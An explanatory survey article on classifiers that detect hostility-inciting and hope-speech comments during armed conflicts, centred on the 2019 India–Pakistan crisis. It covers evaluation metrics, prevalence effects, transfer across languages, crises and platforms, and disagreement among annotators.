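# Detecting Hostility-Inciting Online Comments in Armed Conflict, and How Well the Classifiers Transfer

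## What is a hostility-inciting comment, and how does software flag one?

A hostility-inciting comment urges, justifies or celebrates violence or enmity between the groups or countries in a conflict. During a war, or a crisis that could turn into one, people on both sides argue under news videos and posts, and some call for revenge, cheer a bombing or demand the destruction of the other country. Platforms look for such comments to remove them. Researchers count them, partly because a rise may warn of violence to come.

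In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and India and Pakistan came close to war. Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2019), in *Hope Speech Detection*, collected more than two million comments from 2,890 YouTube videos about those weeks to look for comments that might defuse hostility, which they called hope speech. People looking for incitement also have too many comments to read, so they usually use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a category to new text.

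### Hate speech, dangerous speech and fear speech

Most of the data and methods come from research on related categories, above all hate speech. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a review of how platforms and researchers handle online abuse, gives a typical definition of hate speech as speech that attacks or discriminates against people because of attributes such as race, religion or national origin.

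Suppose two invented countries, Arland and Tessia, are fighting. An Arlander writes "Wipe Tessia off the map". The comment incites hostility because it urges mass violence, but it may not be hate speech, because it targets a state and doesn't attack anyone for a protected identity. Another Arlander writes "Tessians are filth". That is hate speech by almost any definition, but it doesn't call for violence. Under a video of an air strike, someone comments "Good. Now the next town." This commenter uses no slur and names no group, but celebrates one attack and asks for another.

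The definition of hate speech also varies by country. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) point out in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* that free-speech law protects it in the United States, while many other countries define it as targeting minorities in ways that incite violence or unrest.

Susan Benesch proposed the term dangerous speech in the early 2010s for expression with a significant chance of catalysing violence by one group against another. In *Dangerous speech* (2023), she explains that the concept rests on the harm that speech inspires, not on its content alone or the speaker's intent. In the practical guide published by the Dangerous Speech Project, which she founded, violence means bodily harm. The definition covers condoning violence as well as committing it, since in most outbreaks a few people attack and many more condone. It refers to raising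 the risk of violence because observers can seldom prove that a particular speech caused a particular attack.

An analyst judges a message by its content, speaker, audience, social and historical context, and medium. Only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary for it to be dangerous. "Wipe Tessia off the map" carries little danger when posted by an account with no readers, but much more when a militia commander says it to armed men at a comrade's funeral. The guide therefore rules out any list of dangerous words, and a program that sees only the text of a comment lacks much of the information it would need. Researchers who build classifiers usually settle for a narrower definition. In *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media*, Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed (2020) labelled Arabic tweets as dangerous when they stated an intention to hurt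 someone physically. This includes a threat in a quarrel between two strangers, which Benesch's concept would normally exclude because it is about groups.

Fear speech is expression meant to make an audience afraid of a target group. An Arlander might write: "Every year there are more Tessian families in the border towns. Ask yourself who will own your house in ten years." This message contains no insult and no call to action. Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, studied such messages about Muslims in public Indian WhatsApp groups that discuss politics. On Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, the fear speech averaged 0.48 and hate speech 0.57. Fear speech can also have nothing to do with ethnic hostility. Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, note that anti-smoking campaigns also work through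 fear. In a conflict, fear speech starts to become incitement when the writer presents the fear as a reason to strike first.

### From labelled comments to a score

To build a classifier, people first read a sample of comments and mark each one as inciting or not. Verma, Grover and colleagues (2024) document this process well in *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech*, though their posts concern racism during the COVID-19 pandemic, not a war. They gathered about 420,000 Twitter posts by keyword and wrote a codebook, a guide with definitions and examples. They then paid people in the United States and Canada who identified as Asian to label 1,000 of the posts. Three people labelled each post, and the majority decided. The labellers found 954 hateful posts and 246 that provoked violence. Verma and colleagues treat violence-provoking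 speech as a subset of hateful speech, which makes sense when the target is an ethnic community but less sense in a war, where the target is often a state, an army or a town.

The program then needs the comments as numbers. In the older approach the builder chooses features, such as how often "kill", "revenge" or "peace" occurs, or whether a comment contains a word from a list of slurs. Each feature x gets a weight w, and the program adds up the weighted features and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

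z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the scores match the human labels as closely as possible. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is −ln(score) for a comment that people labelled inciting and −ln(1 − score) for one they did not. The penalty for an inciting comment is about 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1, so confident mistakes affect the weights most.

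Word counts ignore word order, so "Kill them, don't talk" and "Talk, don't kill them" produce identical counts. Most recent classifiers start instead from a pretrained language model, which has learned a good deal about word order and meaning by predicting missing words in large amounts of unlabelled text. Verma and colleagues took several of these models, including one called RoBERTa with 354 million parameters. They replaced the part that predicts words with a new layer that sorts posts into two categories, then continued training on the labelled posts, a step called fine-tuning. An alternative, called zero-shot use, is to give a large language model written instructions and no labelled examples.

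A classifier has to be tested on labelled comments that were kept out of its training, or the test will only show what it has memorised. Verma and colleagues trained on 80% of their data and held out 20%. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) uses 80% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, and 10% for the final test.

The finished system scores each new comment, and its operator picks a threshold above which a comment triggers removal, a warning, or review by a moderator. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more misses. The score is easy to misread as a probability. To find posts worth labelling, Verma and colleagues first trained a rough model on 64 examples and drew 1,000 posts that it had scored at 0.9 or more. When they checked 200 of them by hand, only about 30% provoked violence. Figurative language also causes errors. *The unappreciated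 role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* reports that a model called ToxicBERT flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat.

### The measures

Every test sorts comments into four groups. True positives (TP) are inciting comments that the system flagged, and false negatives (FN) are inciting comments that it missed. False positives (FP) are harmless comments that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are harmless comments that it did not flag.

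- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged comments that deserved it.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of inciting comments that the system caught.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless comments that it flagged.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays near the lower of the two: precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.1 gives 0.18.
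- Macro-F1 = the F1 of each category, added up and divided by the number of categories.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be high even for a program that puts everything in the larger category. Macro-F1 avoids this problem by averaging the F1 scores for each category. Alshehri and colleagues compared their classifiers with a baseline that had 58.66% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 36.97%, exactly the figures for a program that puts every tweet in the larger category. Its F1 is about 74% on that category and zero on the other, for an average of 37%. On Saha and colleagues' fear-speech data, an existing hate-speech model and a list of hate words had macro-F1 scores of 0.49 and 0.53, while tossing a coin would give about 0.48.

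Kappa measures annotator agreement, meaning how often people who label the same text choose the same label, after a discount for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two members of Alshehri's team labelled 5,011 tweets and agreed on 97.6% of them, marking 3,570 safe and 1,319 dangerous. But each had marked about 72% of the tweets safe, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 60.1% of the time. Correcting for that chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.976 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or 0.94, though the researchers report 0.90. Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more labellers, was 0.72 for hateful posts and 0.66 for violence-provoking ones in Verma's study. Low agreement can mean careless labelling or a real dispute over what counts as incitement, and kappa alone is not enough to tell which.

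### When the comments sought are rare

Recall is measured only on inciting comments, and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. Precision is measured on flagged comments of both kinds, so it depends on prevalence, the share of all comments that are inciting. As a hypothetical example, a detector with 75% recall and a 5% false-positive rate might be run on a million comments.

| | Half of comments inciting | 2% of comments inciting |
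|---|---|---|
| Inciting comments | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged correctly | 375,000 | 15,000 |
| Flagged wrongly | 25,000 | 49,000 |
| Precision | 94% | 23% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the second it has 980,000 harmless comments to be wrong about, and 5% of those swamp the 15,000 it gets right. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

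If 2% of comments incite hostility, this detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 1.5%, without losing recall, for half of its flags to be correct.

For ordinary hate speech, 2% is probably too high. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used human labels for 240,000 tweets drawn at random from everything posted on one day in September 2022. Hate speech made up 0.7% of tweets on average across the twelve samples and 1.7% in the Indian sample, the highest. Publicly available detection models had an average precision (a measure that covers every possible threshold) of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on the datasets that academics normally use. Rarity explains only part of the drop. The models also gave high scores to tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. These results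 are for general hate speech, and a war may well push the share of hostile comments above 2%, at least for a few days.

Academic test sets, though, often resemble the first column. Bokaei and colleagues compared 14 languages, and about half the posts in most of their test sets are hateful, a balance they chose because equal proportions make languages easier to compare. That suits their purpose, but the resulting F1 scores are not a forecast of performance on a live platform. Differences in the share of positive examples can also distort comparisons between categories. Verma and colleagues report an F1 of 0.89 for detecting hateful posts and 0.69 for violence-provoking ones, and conclude that the second task is harder. It probably is, since their model often confused violence-provoking posts with merely hateful ones. But only 11% of the examples in the violence-provoking task were positive,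 against 34% in the hate task, and that smaller share would lower the score by itself.

Platforms can increase precision by setting a high threshold or using human reviewers. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the company's enforcement precision on Facebook at around 91%. That figure covers all of Meta's policies and doesn't measure how much violating content stayed up.

### Transfer to a new language, crisis or platform

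All of this assumes that the comments a classifier meets resemble the ones it learned from. Transfer means using it where they differ.

In language transfer, a classifier trained on comments in one language sorts comments in another. This can work because the underlying language model was trained on text in many languages before being fine-tuned on labelled posts. Bokaei and colleagues tested language transfer for hate speech by fine-tuning a separate model on each of 14 languages and running every model on all 14 test sets.

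Crisis transfer means using a classifier trained on one conflict to flag comments about another in the same language, or about a later round of the same conflict. "Give them another Balakot" is a plain call for an air strike to anyone who remembers India's claimed raid on Balakot in Pakistan in February 2019. In comments from before that month, Balakot is only a place name. Some conflicts recur often enough for researchers to study this kind of transfer. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) covers six crises between the two countries.

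Platform transfer means applying a classifier built on one platform's data, such as YouTube comments, to another's, such as WhatsApp messages. The WhatsApp posts that Saha and colleagues collected averaged 89 words, far longer than a typical YouTube comment. Moderation also differs between platforms, which affects what researchers can collect. Verma and colleagues had trouble finding explicit calls for violence because Twitter had often already removed them. In *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) reviewed 140 publications and found that English and Twitter dominate the available data. They repeat an earlier warning that a model built on one platform is not guaranteed to work on another.

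A new conflict usually brings all of these changes at once. A team might have trained its classifier on English YouTube comments about Pulwama when a war starts in East Africa. People there write in their own languages, often mixing in English within a single comment. They use whichever platform is popular locally, and they argue about places, leaders and old massacres that don't appear in the training data. Nobody has labelled these comments yet, so the team needs fluent annotators who know the conflict and a codebook that fits it. Getting these may be a bigger obstacle than money, since Verma's 1,000 posts cost about $760 to label.

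If the old classifier then does badly, the team cannot tell from its score whether the language, the crisis or the platform is the cause. Its precision at the old threshold will also change if incitement is more or less common in the new setting, even if it still ranks comments sensibly.

Researchers usually study one change at a time, and mostly on hate speech. The difference between hate speech and incitement affects how posts are labelled. Bokaei and colleagues kept only the hate-speech label from each dataset and counted everything else as non-hate, including posts that the original annotators had called hostile or abusive. Under that rule, "Wipe Tessia off the map" could well count as a negative example, and a classifier that didn't flag it would be scored as correct.

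## How was a classifier built for the 2019 India–Pakistan crisis?

Palakodety and colleagues built their hope-speech classifier from comments about the 2019 India–Pakistan crisis, and they published enough detail to follow most of the work, from the first search query to the final check.

The day after the Pulwama attack of 14 February 2019, Jaish-e-Mohammad, an Islamist militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. Pakistan condemned the attack and denied involvement. On 26 February India announced an air strike on what it said was the group's training base at Balakot. The next day Pakistani forces captured an Indian pilot, and Pakistani media reported that Prime Minister Imran Khan had chaired a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Pakistan said on 28 February that it would release the pilot, and handed him over the next day.

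### Collecting the comments

The team started from six search phrases, among them "Pulwama" and "India Pakistan war". They took related searches from Google Trends and paired these with the names of popular news channels from India, Pakistan and elsewhere, which produced 6,210 queries. They ran the queries on YouTube for the four weeks from 14 February to 13 March and found 6,157 videos. After they discarded irrelevant videos and those with fewer than ten comments, 2,890 remained, with 2.04 million comments from 791,289 users.

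The classifier handles only English. The team used its own language-identification method to pick out 921,235 English comments from 392,460 users. Most of the other comments were in Hindi or Urdu typed in Latin letters. Leaving these out may make the discussion look friendlier than it was, because an earlier study, cited in *Harnessing Code Switching to Transcend the Linguistic Barrier* (KhudaBukhsh, Palakodety and Carbonell, 2020), found that people who tweeted in both English and Hindi more often used Hindi for negative opinions.

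YouTube doesn't show where commenters live, so the researchers searched for phrases such as "I am from" and "love from". They found a nationality for 7,806 users this way, about 2% of the English-language commenters. They counted 4,143 mentions of India and 2,161 of Pakistan and called the participation balanced, though India was mentioned nearly twice as often. People who state their nationality may also differ from those who don't.

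### Counting calls for war and peace

Before training a classifier, the team wanted to track daily changes in calls for war and calls for peace. Sentiment tools, which rate text as positive or negative, did not help. Stanford CoreNLP, a popular one, rated "We will nuke you" as positive, "War is not a solution" as neutral and "Say no to war" as negative. The ratings also changed with punctuation and capital letters. Developers usually design such tools for film and product reviews.

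The researchers made a lexicon instead. They labelled 3,104 phrases from the comments by hand: 310 as peace-seeking, 278 as war-seeking and 2,516 as neutral or unclear. Each peace-seeking phrase in a comment adds one point and each war-seeking phrase takes one away:

score = peace-seeking phrases − war-seeking phrases

A comment scoring above zero counts as peace-seeking and one scoring below zero as war-seeking. "War is not a solution" scores +1, and "War is the only solution, nuke Pakistan" scores −2.

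When one listed phrase contains another, only the longest counts. The paper's example is the comment "we want peace but India is not worth it". The lexicon lists "we want peace" at +1, but if it also lists "we want peace but India" as neutral, the comment scores 0. Labelling so many neutral phrases was worthwhile because some of them replace a shorter phrase that would give a misleading score.

The rule prevents one error, but a contemptuous comment can still score 0 and be treated as neutral. "Pakistan wants peace with India" is on the peace-seeking list, although someone could write it to blame India for the fighting. "We are ready to die" is on the war-seeking list but may be bravado. The paper doesn't report how often the scores agree with a human reader's judgement. Only 7.25% of the English comments contained an intent-expressing phrase, so the lexicon doesn't measure intent in the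 other 93%.

That matters less for following a trend than for judging single comments. In the days after the Pulwama attack, war-seeking comments made up a larger share of the discussion than peace-seeking ones. The order reversed on 27 February, when Pakistan captured the pilot and war looked closest, and peace-seeking comments generally stayed ahead until the end of the period. The word "war" became more common in this peaceful phase because people were writing things like "war is not a solution", so a program that counted the word would have got the trend backwards.

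In *Kashmir*, a longer preprint of the same work, Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2019) compiled a list of insults. They started with two slurs, one for each country, and repeatedly looked up words that people used in similar contexts. They checked 384 candidates by hand and kept 243. The share of comments containing one of these insults stayed roughly constant for all four weeks, so a list of slurs would have missed the change in mood.

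Few people seem to have changed their minds. The lexicon matched war-seeking comments from 7,402 users and peace-seeking comments from 4,407, and only 280 users posted both. The authors conclude that a different group of people spoke up when war became likely. This fits the rise in traffic, which was nearly six times higher on 27 February than on 15 February. But the lexicon would detect a change of sides only if the user posted a listed phrase both before and after, and most comments contain no listed phrase, so the true number who changed sides is probably higher.

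Based on a reading of 200 of the peace-seeking comments, the paper suggests that people feared a real war and that Indians were grateful for the pilot's safe return. Both explanations seem plausible, but the two events came within two days of each other, so the data can't separate their effects.

### Choosing hope speech as the target

The researchers chose to detect comments that might calm the argument, so that a platform could make them more prominent, although the lexicon could also have been the start of a classifier for war-seeking comments. They noted that many people were already working on hate speech, and that finding comments that might bring the two sides together was particularly valuable in a crisis between two nuclear powers. They also pointed out that authorities in India had shut off the internet in areas of unrest to stop hateful messages from spreading, and hoped that their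 method might be useful in such situations.

A comment counts as hope speech if it does any of the following:

- The writer says they come from a neutral country and is positive about both sides.
- The writer says they come from India or Pakistan and is positive about people or institutions of the other country.
- It urges fellow citizens to stay calm.
- The writer says they come from India or Pakistan and criticises something about their own country.
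- It criticises something about both countries.
- It urges both countries to be peaceful.
- It describes the human cost of war and wants to avoid civilian deaths.
- It asks for peace without conditions.

Any of these rules a comment out:

- The writer says they come from India or Pakistan and has nothing positive to say about the other.
- The writer says they come from a neutral country but takes one side.
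- It calls for violence.
- It contains a racial, ethnic or national slur.
- It justifies one side's actions by pointing to what the other did first.

Read literally, the two lists contradict each other. The example given of a writer criticising their own country is "I am from India but Indian media very very bad". This comment says nothing positive about Pakistan, so the first exclusion should remove it. The annotators must have used their judgement in such cases. Some of the inclusions also have little to do with peace. For example, "Both governments are corrupt" qualifies because it criticises both countries.

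Palakodety and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions would be reasonable and that theirs may not work in a conflict with more than two sides.

### Finding enough examples

Hope speech was rare. The researchers read 2,000 random English comments, 500 from each week, and found 49 examples, or 2.45%. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues later found 1.8% in romanised Hindi. At the English rate, the researchers would have had to read about 93,000 random comments, rather than the roughly 10,000 they labelled, to collect the 2,277 examples they used for training and testing.

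They saved the work with active learning, in which a program helps to choose the comments that people label next. The India–Pakistan paper says only that the team combined several active-learning strategies and sampled evenly from the four weeks. The same three researchers explained their procedure step by step in a sister project on the Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar. Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2019), in *Voice for the Voiceless*, looked for YouTube comments that defended the Rohingya, and went through five stages:

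1. They wrote or picked 11 example comments, six supportive and five not.
2. They labelled 300 random comments and found 32 supportive ones, about 11%.
3. They turned every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar comments close together, and labelled the nearest neighbours of the six supportive examples. About a third of these were supportive.
4. They trained a first classifier and labelled the 1,000 comments that it scored highest. This added 611 supportive comments and 389 mistakes, which are useful because they show the program what it gets wrong.
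5. They retrained it and labelled 1,000 comments with scores near 0.5, where the program was least sure.

The labelling produced 1,391 supportive comments and 1,399 others. F1 rose from 43% after the third stage to 76% after the fifth, but F1 also rises when supportive comments make up more of the test set, even if the classifier hasn't improved. The researchers drew each test set from the comments labelled so far, and the share of supportive comments in that pool had grown from about 20% to 50%. AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random supportive comment above a random comment of the other kind, doesn't depend on that share, and it stayed at about 84% throughout. However, the last stage also filled the test set with difficult comments, so AUC may understate the progress. It's unclear from these two measures how much the extra labelling helped.

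Two people fluent in English labelled each batch of comments separately, then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement (kappa) was at least 0.82 in every round. This produced 2,277 hope-speech comments and 7,716 others.

### Results

The classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a comment's features into a score between 0 and 1. The features were the comment's words and its two- and three-word sequences, its lexicon score, and its embedding. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the labelled comments, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%. They repeated this with 100 random splits and averaged the results.

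| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 82.0% | 74.6% | 78.1% |
| Word sequences and lexicon score | 82.0% | 73.6% | 77.6% |
| Word sequences, lexicon score and embedding | 82.0% | 75.4% | 78.5% |

The three rows are practically the same, since F1 varied by more than two points between random splits. The lexicon score, which took thousands of labelled phrases to build, added nothing. This isn't surprising, since the classifier already takes three-word sequences such as "we want peace" as input. Stanford CoreNLP had an F1 of 33% when used to detect hope speech on the same task, though the authors concede that the comparison is unfair because the tool was designed for something else.

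The team then ran the classifier on unlabelled comments. It flagged 111, and people who checked them found that 94 were hope speech, a precision of about 85%. The team would have expected about three in a random sample of 111 comments.

That precision is surprisingly high, because hope speech made up 23% of the labelled comments but only about 2.5% of all comments, and precision normally falls with prevalence. The test figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5%, which would give a precision of only 28% on ordinary comments. Active learning probably explains part of the gap, because it tends to fill a labelled set with comments that resemble hope speech but aren't. Most comments under a news video look nothing like a plea for peace, so they are easy to reject.

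The other possible explanation is that the classifier flagged very little. The researchers checked only the comments it flagged, so they did not measure recall. The paper reports a sample of 1,000 comments from each day, which would be 28,000 over four weeks. At 2.45% prevalence, about 690 of those should be hope speech, so finding 94 would mean a recall of about 14%, far below the 75% in the test. If the sample was instead 1,000 comments from each week, as the earlier random sample might suggest, it should have contained about 98, and the classifier would have found nearly all of them. The paper doesn't give the total sample size, so the 85% figure may describe a classifier that misses about six out of seven hope speech comments.

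### Limits of the design

The training and test comments came from the same four weeks and the same set of videos. Random splitting puts comments about the captured pilot in both sets, so the program can learn that thanking Pakistani soldiers for looking after him is a sign of hope speech, which can raise its test score. That may not help in a crisis without a captured pilot. The data would have allowed training on the first weeks and testing on the last, which would have been a harder test and closer to how a platform would use such a system. The crises of 2025 are a more demanding test of whether such methods keep working.

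The more serious limit for detecting incitement is that the classifier was trained to find hope speech rather than incitement. About 97.5% of the comments were not hope speech, but most of those did not incite anyone either. They presumably include condolences for the dead, arguments about aircraft and complaints about the news presenter. "I am from India and proud of our pilot" is not hope speech because it says nothing positive about Pakistan, but it is harmless. Treating low scores as hostile would therefore flag nearly the whole discussion.

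The project's only tools for finding hostile comments are two lists, one of 278 war-seeking phrases and one of 243 insults, which catch only people who use those exact words. The comments would be good material for an incitement classifier, but people would have to relabel them with a different codebook.

### Later uses

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues ran the English classifier on comments that mixed Hindi and English. It flagged 199 comments, 149 of them correctly. A bigger change of setting came in spring 2021, when a wave of COVID-19 left Indian hospitals short of oxygen. Many Pakistanis tweeted their sympathy, while others wrote that India deserved it. In *Empathy and Hope*, Yoo, Palakodety and colleagues (2021) wanted to separate the supportive tweets from the rest. Because these tweets were about a health crisis, the results don't show how the classifier would perform on comments about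 fighting.

They first drew pairs of tweets, one with a supportive hashtag such as #IndiaNeedsOxygen and one with a hostile hashtag. The hope-speech classifier gave the tweet with the supportive hashtag the higher score in 69% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and a classifier trained on empathetic responses to general news stories got 48%. The 69% is a rough figure because hashtags are poor labels. Annotators read 1,000 tweets with supportive hashtags and judged only 44% to be supportive, since many people had used the hashtags to attack India.

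The team then used the old classifiers to label new training data. They took each classifier's 1,000 highest-scoring tweets with supportive hashtags as positive examples, added low-scoring tweets as negative ones, and trained a new model without labelling any of them by hand. Its F1 on hand-labelled tweets was 80.6%, against 81.1% for a model trained on human labels and 48.6% for one trained on hashtags alone. This is probably the project's most useful result, since an imperfect classifier from an earlier crisis gave the team a quick start on the next problem. The new model also worked on YouTube, where 70 of the 100 comments it ranked highest under Pakistani news videos about COVID-19 were supportive. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) compares empathy models on several datasets, including these tweets.

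Other researchers now use "hope speech" much more broadly. *EmoHopeSpeech* (2025), an English and Arabic dataset by Zaghouani and Biswas, defines it as hope, positivity, encouragement or a constructive outlook, giving the example "We will succeed in the end despite the difficulties."

In a war, the broader definition of hope speech can cover comments that don't call for peace. Sharqawi and Zaghouani (2026), in *AraHopeCorpus*, labelled 10,000 Arabic YouTube comments about the war in Gaza and classed 64.3% as hope speech. Half of those were religious encouragement and a third were general support. Only 24 of the 6,430 hope-speech comments were about unity or peace. Their example of hope speech is "Victory is near, God willing", which may comfort people under bombardment but meets none of the eight criteria from 2019. They excluded explicit calls for violence from the data, so the 64.3% isn't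 a share of all comments. A classifier trained on this corpus would detect solidarity within one side, while the 2019 classifier detects goodwill between the sides, so it couldn't replace the 2019 classifier and comparing their F1 scores would be meaningless.

### Promoting good comments or removing bad ones

Palakodety and colleagues make the fullest argument for promoting supportive comments in their Rohingya project. They point out that removing hate speech does nothing for people who are missing from the discussion. Few Rohingya could answer the English-language comments about them, because many spoke little English, lacked internet access or were busy surviving. They imagine an Indian commenter who says politely that India is overpopulated and can't take in refugees. No moderator would delete this, and nobody in a thread full of such comments would be speaking for the refugees. Making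 supportive comments more visible could change that, and the classifier made them easier to find. Of the 100 comments it ranked highest, 88 were supportive, compared with 11% of random ones.

Promotion also has an advantage that the paper doesn't discuss. Promoting a comment by mistake usually just gives an ordinary comment more readers, whereas removing one by mistake silences someone, so a platform can tolerate more mistakes when it promotes comments. Low recall also matters less, because the platform needs only a few good comments to put at the top of a thread.

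A more serious mistake by the Rohingya classifier was to surface a comment that defended the refugees but said Myanmar's government was like animals, not human beings. The authors ask where to draw the line with such comments. Dehumanising language of this kind is common in dangerous speech, and a platform that promoted the comment would be spreading it. As the authors recommend, someone would have to check comments before the platform highlighted them.

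The papers also don't test whether peaceful comments calm anyone down. They define hope speech by what a comment says and assume its effect on readers. An Indian angry about Pulwama might be moved by a friendly message from Lahore, or might take it for propaganda, especially if YouTube had pinned it. A platform could test this by showing the comments to only some users and comparing what the two groups write. Promoting peaceful comments is a reasonable idea, but there is no evidence yet that it helps, and it doesn't remove the calls for violence.

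The classifier could also be misused. Yoo and colleagues warn that anyone could easily adapt their technique to censor empathetic comments. A hope speech classifier could be used the same way, and the danger is greater because the definition of hope speech includes people criticising their own country. A wartime government could use the classifier's output to start a list of citizens who had done so.

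## Who decides what counts as incitement, and do annotators agree?

Palakodety and colleagues' two annotators agreed closely on what counted as hope speech, but people usually agree less about hostile comments. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) scored how much expert annotators disagreed about each social media post in a set. The average disagreement score was 0.13 for posts that most annotators thought harmless and 0.50 for posts that most thought hateful. Those posts came from general hate-speech data. Comments about a war are even harder to agree on, because their meaning often depends on facts outside the text and the people who know those facts often belong to one of the sides.

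### Who speaks, to whom and when

The comment "Time to clean up the river bank" is normally about litter, but it is probably incitement if it was posted the week after a militia drowned Tessians there. An annotator who reads it a year later without the date can't tell which it is.

Real cases can be as hard to spot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) describes building a hate-speech classifier with Sudanese peacebuilders during the current war. The peacebuilders, who worked as annotators, recognised that an Arabic term meaning "the wonderful ones" had come to be used for ethnic hate speech. Even a native speaker who wasn't following the online conversation closely could take it for praise.

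The rest of the thread matters too. *Factoring Hate Speech* (2023), which presents a scheme for labelling hate against Jews, showed annotators each message without the conversation around it, and acknowledges that this misses messages that only agree with someone else's hateful post. In a war, a thread may contain one explicit call to burn a village and forty replies that say "yes", which look harmless on their own.

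In *Mapping Violence*, Tasnim, Sen Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to account for who is speaking when labelling Bangla comments. Under their rules, a harsh generalisation may not count as hate speech if the commenter is talking about their own community, but it does if they are talking about another. Because the team had removed usernames and collected comments individually, annotators could apply this rule only when the wording revealed the commenter's community. The protocol also requires annotators to label the literal meaning first and not to assume a context they are unsure of. This probably makes the labels more consistent but causes annotators to miss veiled incitement.

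### A threat to a state or to a people

Verma and colleagues' codebook excludes speech aimed at countries, organisations and political figures. They also dropped "ccpvirus", which refers to the Chinese Communist Party, from their search terms. In a war, the codebook's rule would exclude threats against a country, such as "Wipe Tessia off the map".

Tasnim and colleagues keep such comments but label them "non-communal violence". One of their examples calls Israel a terrorist group and asks God to destroy it. The class also includes misogynistic abuse and threats against individuals, so anyone who wanted only calls to destroy a country would have to relabel it.

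Annotators also disagree about how to separate political attacks from ethnic ones. For *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (2019), two annotators labelled one sample of tweets mentioning Jews and another mentioning Israel, and they disagreed more about the Israel sample. In Ethiopia, where most parties have an ethnic base, the two kinds of attack can be impossible to separate. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (Ayele, Jalew and colleagues, 2024) includes an Amharic tweet about "the terrorist Oromo-led government". All five annotators called it hateful, but they disagreed about whether it attacked an ethnic group, a political one or both.

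A similar dispute arose in Kenya over how to classify the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, who held power at the time. One annotator for *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) labeled them ethnic minorities and another labeled them indigenous groups. After several discussions, the team created a new label, "large ethnic groups".

### Quotation, reporting and sarcasm

People who receive threats often repost them, and journalists quote them. Verma and colleagues therefore exclude posts that counter violent speech, describe the writer's own experience or report an attack. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) has a related rule for arguments between users, under which accusing someone of hatred is hateful only if the accuser adds something degrading.

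Both rules require the annotator to guess why someone posted. A person who shares an enemy commander's speech without comment may be documenting a crime, warning followers, or trying to make them angry enough to retaliate, and the text is the same in each case.

Sarcasm also leads annotators to disagree. The annotation rules for *Joint Detection* treat an explicit statement of hate as hateful unless it is clearly ironic, so annotators must judge whether the irony is clear. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), people in several English-speaking countries labelled the same 1,580 posts, and the countries' labels differed on 692 of them, mainly because of sarcasm and personal bias on divisive topics. The posts were all in English and weren't conflict data. War adds partisan irony, such as praising the enemy's "brave" pilots after they hit a hospital.

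### Annotators who belong to a side

The people best able to understand wartime comments are often relatives, neighbours or fellow citizens of those under attack. Cheboi and colleagues' Sudanese annotators sometimes read posts about atrocities that had just happened. In interviews afterwards, they said that trauma and ideology inevitably bias the judgements of anyone so close to the events.

Researchers on the war in Gaza face the same difficulty. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), several teams labelled news posts about the war for bias and propaganda. One team, described in *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024), used master's students in law and IT at Birzeit University, in the West Bank. The students were qualified and had extensive training, but they lived in a society at war with one of the parties. The FIGNEWS organisers also raise the possibility that knowing whether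 a post was originally in Hebrew or Arabic may have influenced the annotators before they judged its content.

One person labelled all 736 messages for *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), so it has no measure of agreement between annotators. It reports that the boundary between neutral and partisan was unclear in many messages. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), which describes a competition to detect support for either side, used trained annotators and a process for settling disagreements. It says some bias is still likely to remain, and warns that models may learn the annotators' habits along with the language.

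Outsiders usually can't check who decided what counts as incitement or whether the annotators agreed. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language and found that 78 gave no information about who the annotators were. Only three recorded annotators' political leanings, which would matter most in a war.

### How four projects labelled their data

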